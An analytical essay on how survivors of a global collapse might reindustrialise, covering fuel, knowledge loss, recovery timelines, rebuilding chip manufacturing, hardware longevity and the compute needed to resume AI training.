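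Coal statistics are somewhat unreliable. Global Energy Monitor's *Coal reserves* notes that American totals differ 200-fold depending on the definition. In 2004 Germany cut its proven reserves of hard coal from 23 billion tonnes to 0.183 billion without publishing an explanation, according to Energy Watch Group (2007). Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016) report in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* that estimates of the world's recoverable coal have fallen by two-thirds since the 1990s. These cuts probably matter little to survivors, because most of the coal removed from the estimates is too deep or costly to mine even with modern equipment. Settling the argument would require an estimate of how much coal people could reach with hand tools, which nobody seems to have made.

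The amount of coal left for survivors also depends on when the collapse happens. The world mines about 9 billion tonnes of coal a year, and at that rate it would use about a fifth of its present reserves in 25 years. Shallow coal would run down faster because companies prefer it for its low cost, but a good deal would remain if the collapse came within the next few decades. MacAskill's worry about coal depletion therefore applies mainly to a collapse a century or more from now.

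Survivors without coal could burn charcoal, which people make by heating wood with little air. Dartnell notes that modern industry needs heat from burning fuel, but that the fuel need not be fossil. Brazil still makes millions of tonnes of iron a year with charcoal. The main drawback is the amount of land needed, which depends on how fast trees grow. The next table is based on assumed values of 5 tonnes of dry wood per hectare per year, 5 tonnes of wood per tonne of charcoal, and 1 tonne of charcoal per tonne of iron.

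| Britain in 1850 | Wood needed per year | Managed woodland | Share of Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 2.3 million tonnes of iron | 11.5 million tonnes | 2.3 million hectares | 10% |
| Replacing all 60 million tonnes of coal | 90 million tonnes | 18 million hectares | Nearly 80% |

Britain could have made its iron with charcoal, but it did not have enough land to replace all its coal with wood and also feed itself. A depopulated world would not have to choose between fuel and food, because the 18 million hectares of woodland needed to replace Britain's coal is less than half a percent of the world's forests. Labour and transport would limit production instead, because woodcutters have to gather fuel from a wide area and move it by cart or boat, whereas miners can dig coal from one place.

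Hydropower could do much of the work that steam engines once did. The historian John Kanefsky estimated that all of Britain's steam engines and waterwheels provided about 2.3 million horsepower (1.7 gigawatts) in 1870. Hoover Dam can produce about 2 gigawatts when its reservoir is full. In a typical year it generates enough electricity to melt about 7 million tonnes of scrap steel, three times the iron that Britain made in 1850. Concrete dams can stand for centuries, but their generators need spare parts, so survivors would have to repair the generators while somebody still knew how. They could build small waterwheels and simple generators at any time.

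On these numbers, Dartnell is right that fuel would be scarcer and more expensive than in 1700, but the scarcity would probably slow a second industrial revolution rather than prevent it.

### Knowledge and institutions

The world has about 2.6 million libraries, around 700,000 of them in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. Most abandoned books would burn or rot, but some in dry climates could last for centuries. Survivors who read that germs cause disease, or that a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire generates electricity, would not have to rediscover what originally took people thousands of years to learn. Anything stored only on computers would probably be lost.

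Some skills are hard to learn from books. Builders stopped making Roman concrete for well over a thousand years, although the Pantheon was still standing. Islanders in the Torres group, in the Pacific, lost the skill of building seagoing canoes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes such losses to small populations. He argues that most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher, and that only a large group will include a few who surpass the teacher and pass on an improvement. A community of several hundred people might therefore lose its metalworkers' tacit knowledge within a few generations, even if it kept its books.

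Institutions leave even less behind. A speaker quoted in the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* argued that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them. An ironworks likewise needs customers, lenders and some protection against theft. People who remembered courts and companies would know what to aim for, but their grandchildren would know these institutions only from stories. Still, some institutions might survive a collapse, since laws and religious customs have often outlasted the states that created them.

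Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, gives a reason to expect more trouble from a collapse today than from past ones. Kemp argues that ordinary people often came through the fall of an empire well because they could keep farming without it. Most people today depend on distant suppliers for almost everything. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of the book, notes that even in ancient times, regions that specialised in a single crop suffered badly when long-distance trade ended.

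### Whether the Industrial Revolution was a fluke

Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the climate became stable about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that people would farm again if they lost the practice. Industrialization began only once, in Britain, and sceptics think it needed an unusual combination of conditions. Britain had accessible coal, high wages that made machines worth buying, trade with its colonies, and a culture that respected experiment. Chance may also have played a part. According to *Studies in Earth system economic history*, a thesis, people first adopted coal to heat their homes, and the cold climate of the time would have strongly affected that demand.

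Coal is central to many of these accounts. In *Energy, history, and the humanities*, Turnbull (2021) writes that the historians John Nef, Edward Wrigley and Rolf Sieferle explained the Industrial Revolution as a result of coal use, but he warns against assuming that energy determines history. China also had plenty of coal, and it did not industrialize first.

Industrialization started independently only once, in Britain, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, because other countries could then copy or buy British machines before they had the chance to invent their own. Other societies may also have come close. In China under the Northern Song dynasty, from 960 to 1127, iron production rose sharply, and people used blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines. That growth stalled in the thirteenth century, and historians disagree about whether China was unlucky or lacked something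 essential.

Even if inventing industry was a fluke, survivors would mostly be copying it. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in roughly 50 years by using methods that other countries had already developed. But China could also buy machines and hire engineers from abroad, while survivors of a worldwide collapse would have only books and broken machines. Industrializing again would therefore be harder than it was for China from 1970, but easier than it was for Britain from 1700.

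### How long recovery might take

The most careful estimate based on past societies is by Florian Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse*. He divides the path from hunting and gathering to industry into three stages:

| Stage | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | The spread of farming in the Near East, and recoveries from prehistoric population declines |
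| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | 23 regional histories |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

Jehn estimates that industrializing again would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He assumes a suitable climate and no help from inherited technology. He also assumes that every stage happens, though he doubts this for the first and last. If survivors kept farming, reading and working metal, only the last stage would remain.

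Rodriguez wrote a draft on the same question in 2019 and 2020, and later published it with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. It assumes that survivors lose both industry and farming but resume farming within years. If history ran again from that point, her best guess is that industry would take 10,000 years on average to appear, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialize. She then divides these times by 3 to 90, because survivors would inherit so much from our civilization. That gives 100 to 3,700 years in the first case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the second.

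The speed-up is the product of several guessed factors. Knowledge contributes a factor of 1.1 to 2, population growth 1.1 to 3, and surviving institutions and values 5 to 10. Leftover goods and scarcer resources together contribute 0.5 to 1.5, and hostility to technology 0.9 to 1. Most of the gain therefore comes from institutions and values, although she calls that factor very speculative. Without it, the speed-up falls to between 0.5 and 9, and the better case becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

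Critics of the draft thought it far too pessimistic. One suggested that recovery would take about 200 years, half to reach the level of ancient Athens and half to rebuild industry from relics and diagrams. This critic argued mainly that inventing machines took most of the time in the past, and that a ruler who knew cannons and aircraft were possible would pay people to make them. Another expected most early twentieth-century technology to return within 10 years, which would require survivors to keep far more of the existing equipment running than seems likely.

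If literate farming communities of several million people survive and stay in contact, a few centuries seems a reasonable guess for how long reindustrialization would take. If survivors return to hunting and gathering and lose the ability to read, Jehn's figure of several thousand years is a better guide. Either delay would put transformative AI far beyond any current forecast.

### Another collapse on the way

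These estimates mostly leave out a second disaster that sends survivors back to the start. Suppose recovery needs T years without interruption, and new collapses happen at a constant rate of h a year. The average time until recovery is then

(e^(hT) − 1) / h.

| Uninterrupted years needed | One new collapse per 5,000 years | One new collapse per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 204 | 221 |
| 500 | 526 | 649 |
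| 5,000 | 8,600 | 147,000 |

Further collapses hardly matter if recovery is quick, but they could delay a slow recovery almost indefinitely. The bottom row is too pessimistic for most disasters, because scattered societies rarely collapse at the same time, and those that survive can teach the others. Jehn's figures also come from real societies, so they already include some setbacks. He cites a study of populations over the past 30,000 years in which most declines lasted 100 to 500 years. Societies that had been through more declines recovered faster, but modern civilization has been through few.

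Each attempt to industrialize again would use up some of the scrap metal and shallow coal. Rodriguez's draft suggests that enough resources remain to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but not many.

The draft puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%. That range accounts only for the risk that a natural disaster drives humanity extinct first, on the assumption that people would otherwise industrialize eventually. It therefore leaves out most reasons for doubt, including fuel shortages and lost skills. Rodriguez later said she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years. A commenter on the coal-mine proposal assumed a 5% chance that industry would never return.

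In a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield considers it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or that civilization would never recover, though he can't rule out either. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the society that recovered.

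## Rebuilding chips and computing after a collapse

Once survivors of a collapse had electricity and basic chemistry again, they would probably need another 30 to 60 years to make chips like those of 2006 to 2010. Hundreds of thousands of these chips could train a model about as capable as GPT-4, using AI methods that are already public. If restoring basic industry took centuries, nearly all of today's chips would have failed by then. The main ideas of AI would be much easier to save, because they fit into a few books.

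### From quartz to an AI chip

Chips start with quartz, which is common. Heating it with carbon in an electric furnace gives silicon that is about 98% pure, but chips can tolerate only about one foreign atom in a billion. Chemical companies turn the silicon into a liquid compound, distil it repeatedly and grow pure silicon from its vapour. Wafer makers then melt this silicon, slowly pull out a single large crystal and saw it into wafers. The crucible that holds the molten silicon also has to be made of very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Survivors elsewhere would have to find another deposit or purify their own quartz.

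A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so factories need clean rooms. Building them is one of the easier problems. Around 1960 an engineer at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that a steady flow of filtered air from ceiling to floor carries dust away, and anyone with fans and good filters could copy the idea.

Lithography is much harder. The light that prints a pattern changes a coating on the wafer, and the factory then etches or adds material where the pattern allows. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) traces the main steps. The first deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine reached factories in 1988. In 2004 ASML shipped its first immersion machine, which sharpens the image with a layer of water above the wafer. Commercial production with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light began in 2019.

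A factory with all the right machines still has to control hundreds of steps almost perfectly. If a chip takes n steps and each succeeds with probability s, the share of working chips is s^n. With 1,000 steps, 37% of chips work if the success rate per step is 99.9%, but only 0.004% work if it is 99%.

Larger chips are also harder to make, because each one has more room for defects. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of chips without one is

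e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, covered about 0.12 square centimetres. At one defect per square centimetre, 89% of such chips would work, but only 0.03% of chips as large as Nvidia's H100 would. Survivors would therefore have to start with small, simple chips and reduce the defects over years of production.

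People rebuilding chip production would also need design software. Engineers laid out the Intel 4004 largely by hand, but nobody could place the 80 billion transistors of an Nvidia H100 that way, so designers need good computers to design better ones. Computers that still worked would help if someone had kept the software and could run it without an online licence check.

The last requirement is a large market. APNIC Labs cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that worldwide chip revenue was $602 billion in 2022, or about $75 per person. At the same spending per person, a society of 100 million people would have a chip market of $7.5 billion a year. That could support a factory like the ones Intel built in the mid-2000s, which cost about $3 billion each, but hardly a modern 2-nanometre line, which costs around ten times as much.

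### The slow case

| Year | Milestone | Transistors | Years after the first transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | First transistor, at Bell Labs | 1 | 0 |
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 24 |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3 million | 46 |
| 2006 | Nvidia 8800 GTX | 680 million | 59 |
| 2010 | Nvidia GTX 580 | 3 billion | 63 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 75 |

Getting from the first transistor to the H100 took 75 years. The work started in a rich country with large electrical and chemical companies, and the American military soon paid for early production. A smaller or poorer society could take longer, even if it knew exactly what to build.

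But survivors could skip many dead ends. The first transistors used germanium, and manufacturers took more than a decade to switch mostly to silicon. Low and colleagues note that ASML tried liquid xenon in its EUV light source before settling on tin droplets. Survivors with a good textbook would avoid both detours. Unlike investors in 1960, they would also know that the effort can succeed.

Working samples would help less as chips became more complicated. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 1974 8080 processor by the end of the decade, partly by studying it layer by layer. Although they had a large electronics industry, they fell further behind in later generations. A microscope shows a chip's finished structure, but not the temperatures, gases and timings used to make it.

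Survivors would miss tacit knowledge most. Low and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which seven experts considered skilled people China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as money, blueprints and inspection equipment combined. They also report that after Liang Mong Song, an engineer who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, joined the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, the share of working chips from its 14-nanometre process rose from 3% to 95% in less than a year.

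### How fast latecomers have caught up

Taiwan and South Korea are the most encouraging cases. In 1976 a Taiwanese government institute licensed an ageing chip process from the American company RCA and sent about 40 engineers there to learn it. TSMC started in 1987, was close to the leading manufacturers by about 2000 and had overtaken Intel by 2018. Samsung entered the computer memory market in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron, and by 1992 it was developing new generations before its rivals. Catching up took roughly 10 to 25 years, but both countries could buy the machines and materials, send people abroad to learn and sell chips to the whole world.

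China's EUV programme is closer to the survivors' position because ASML cannot sell it EUV machines. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the electronics company Huawei coordinates the work of thousands of engineers in the programme. China has offered chip experts from abroad signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while cameras film their desks, and earn a bonus when they succeed. The third phase of China's main chip fund, which covers lithography among other things, is worth $48 billion.

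The engineers finished a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but by October 2026 it had still not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. They told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. It also contains parts from old ASML machines, and its mirrors are much worse than those ASML gets from Zeiss.

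Later reports suggest that a commercial machine is still far off. In autumn 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source, whereas commercial machines need about 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares the prototype with Western sources from 2007 to 2012, but warns that the company probably measured the power before any mirrors absorbed some of the light. Specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade, and suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and weaken export controls.

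Analysts at the bank UBS agree that China is unlikely to catch up this decade. They judged from patents that China is about where ASML was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Low and colleagues expect large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2044. They added ASML's development times to several Chinese starting points, which assumes that copying takes as long as inventing, so their method can't test whether copying is faster.

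DUV machines are a better test, because China has worked on them for longer. The pioneers took 16 years to get from the first DUV machine to the first immersion machine. The Shanghai company SMEE began work on DUV in 2002, but China started producing its own immersion machines only 24 years later, in 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), China produces five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

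The comparison is somewhat unfair to China. The pioneers had been making simpler lithography machines for years before 1988, while SMEE started almost from nothing. Chinese chipmakers could also buy better machines from ASML, so they had little reason to test domestic ones. SMEE built a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 and has still not sold that model commercially. After a collapse, chipmakers could not buy better machines and would have to use whatever local engineers could build. But those engineers would have no colleagues who had worked at ASML and no second-hand parts in good condition.

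One person can make a simple chip at home. Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with six transistors in his parents' garage in 2018 and one with 100 transistors in 2021. The second chip's features were about as fine as those of the Intel 4004. He bought pure wafers and chemicals and repaired second-hand laboratory equipment, so he skipped the steps that depend most on suppliers. His work suggests that a small team with documents could quickly regain the technology of about 1970 if others supplied the materials. Nobody has done anything similar for the technology of 2006.

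The estimate of 30 to 60 years is a judgement based on these cases. The low end assumes that survivors save about half the original time by skipping dead ends, and that tens of millions of people are in contact and can trade. At the high end, the lack of suppliers and experienced engineers cancels out those savings. A society of a few million people might take much longer or stop at simpler chips.

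### How long old hardware and data would last

Some of the evidence about old equipment comes from measurement, and some from manufacturers' claims.

| Item | What is known | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disks in use | About 1.6% failed in 2024 at the storage company Backblaze | Measured |
| Solar panels | Typically lose about 0.5% of their output a year | Measured |
| Chips from the 1970s | Computers on the Voyager space probes still work after 49 years, with some faults | A few cases |
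| Solid-state drives without power | A worn consumer drive must keep its data for one year at 30°C | Industry standard |
| Archival film | 500 to 1,000 years | Manufacturers' extrapolation |
| Paper | Many books have lasted over 500 years | Historical record |

Nobody has measured how AI chips age over decades, because current ones are only a few years old. If 3% to 9% failed each year, the range used earlier for working data centres, the number left from a million would be as follows.

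| Years in use | 3% fail each year | 9% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 740,000 | 390,000 |
| 50 | 220,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 48,000 | 80 |

The real numbers after 50 or 100 years would probably be lower, since failures become more common as parts wear out. One cause is electromigration, in which the current gradually pushes metal atoms along a chip's wires until a gap forms. The expected life of a wire is roughly proportional to

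J^(−n) × e^(E/kT),

where J is the current per unit of area, n is usually between 1 and 2, E is the energy an atom needs to move, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. With typical values, cooling a chip from 85°C to 55°C makes its wires last about ten times as long. Survivors could therefore extend a chip's life by running it slowly and keeping it cool.

In 2025 TechSpot described a thought experiment by the researcher LaurieWired about a world that stops producing new chip designs. She imagined that electromigration would gradually destroy the most advanced processors, and computing could fall back by decades because older chips with thicker wires last longer. The programmer John Carmack replied that better-optimised software could make up for some of the loss. The physics is sound, but the timing is speculative, and other parts may well fail first. Thousands of Nvidia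 boards in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, failed because small resistors on them corroded.

Chips in dry, sealed storage should last much longer than chips in use, since no current flows through them. Suppliers of aircraft parts sell chips that are decades old. A careful community that ran a few machines and kept the rest as spares might have some working AI chips after 50 years, but probably very few after 200.

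### Whether stored models could help survivors

In the first decades, survivors could use AI without a data centre. A model with eight billion weights, which anyone can download today, takes up about four gigabytes when compressed and runs on a good laptop. One or two solar panels could power the laptop. The model can answer questions about wells, infections or crop diseases, and translate manuals.

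How much this would help is uncertain, since AI gave novices no clear advantage over the internet alone in the 2026 laboratory trial. Survivors would have no internet, so AI might help them more, but they would also have fewer ways to notice its mistakes. Low and colleagues think AI could speed up Chinese lithography, particularly the millions of lines of software in each machine, but they expect experiments with physical materials to remain slow, as they would for survivors. Survivors would probably benefit most from using AI early, while the computers still worked, to decide what to print, store and teach.

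After a few centuries, people could use only models that someone had moved to a durable medium. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code on 186 reels of film in a mine in the Norwegian Arctic. A model with a trillion weights would need about 18 of these reels. Ordinary paper is less practical, because even a four-gigabyte model would fill about 1.3 million pages of text.

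Future engineers might also recover data from old disks. Matt Putz argues in a forum comment that people would try hard to regain lost knowledge and could plausibly overcome obstacles such as unreadable hard drives, especially once their own technology was nearly advanced enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is reasonable but untested, and by that stage engineers would have less need for the old AI models.

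### Resuming AI research

A library that kept a few dozen papers and textbooks would save researchers most of the time it took to get from the first neural networks of the 1950s to the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The paper that introduced the transformer is 15 pages long, and a simple program that trains one takes a few hundred lines of code. Survivors would still lose unpublished methods and the practical judgement needed for very large training runs.

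The amount of compute available would then determine how fast progress could be, though better methods reduce how much a given result requires. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests after training that used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The next table shows how many chips of different ages would be needed to repeat V3's training within a year, running at 40% of their maximum speed.

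| Chip | Year | Process | Chips needed | Electricity for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 800 nm | 4 billion | 60 gigawatts |
| Nvidia 8800 GTX | 2006 | 90 nm | 760,000 | 120 megawatts |
| Nvidia GTX 580 | 2010 | 40 nm | 165,000 | 40 megawatts |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 840 | 0.3 megawatts |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 260 | 0.2 megawatts |

A society with the technology of 1993 could not do it, but one with the technology of 2006 or 2010 could, and the Nvidia chips from those two years did not need EUV lithography. The figures for the older chips are optimistic, because those chips had little memory and slow connections to each other. But methods have also improved since 2024. If they became three times as efficient every year, two more years would cut the number of chips needed to a ninth.

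Running a saved model takes far less compute than training one. A single Pentium would need about ten minutes to produce each word with the eight-billion-weight model, while chips like the GTX 580 could produce dozens of words a second if they had enough memory between them. A society that had kept the weights could have useful AI some years before it had enough computing power to train its own.

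Transformative AI may require much more computation than GPT-4 did. If it took a thousand times as many operations as V3, training it within a year would take 165 million chips like the GTX 580. A recovering society would then have to develop several more generations of chips, and might need EUV after all or some other way to fit more computing power into each chip. Huawei is looking for an alternative because it cannot buy EUV machines. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), its target is to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, partly by shortening the connections inside its chips.

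Survivors might also ban AI research if they blamed the collapse on a war over AI. Putz expects that if civilization collapsed after AGI, knowing that it had once existed would radically change how a later society governed the technology. But survivors of a collapse before AGI would know only about less capable systems and would have no proof that AGI was possible.

A worldwide refusal to develop AI after a collapse would be hard to maintain. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italy closed its nuclear power stations, but France kept building them. People would also want chips for telephones, medicine and accounting long before anyone could train a large model, so a ban on AI might not stop them from rebuilding the technology it requires.
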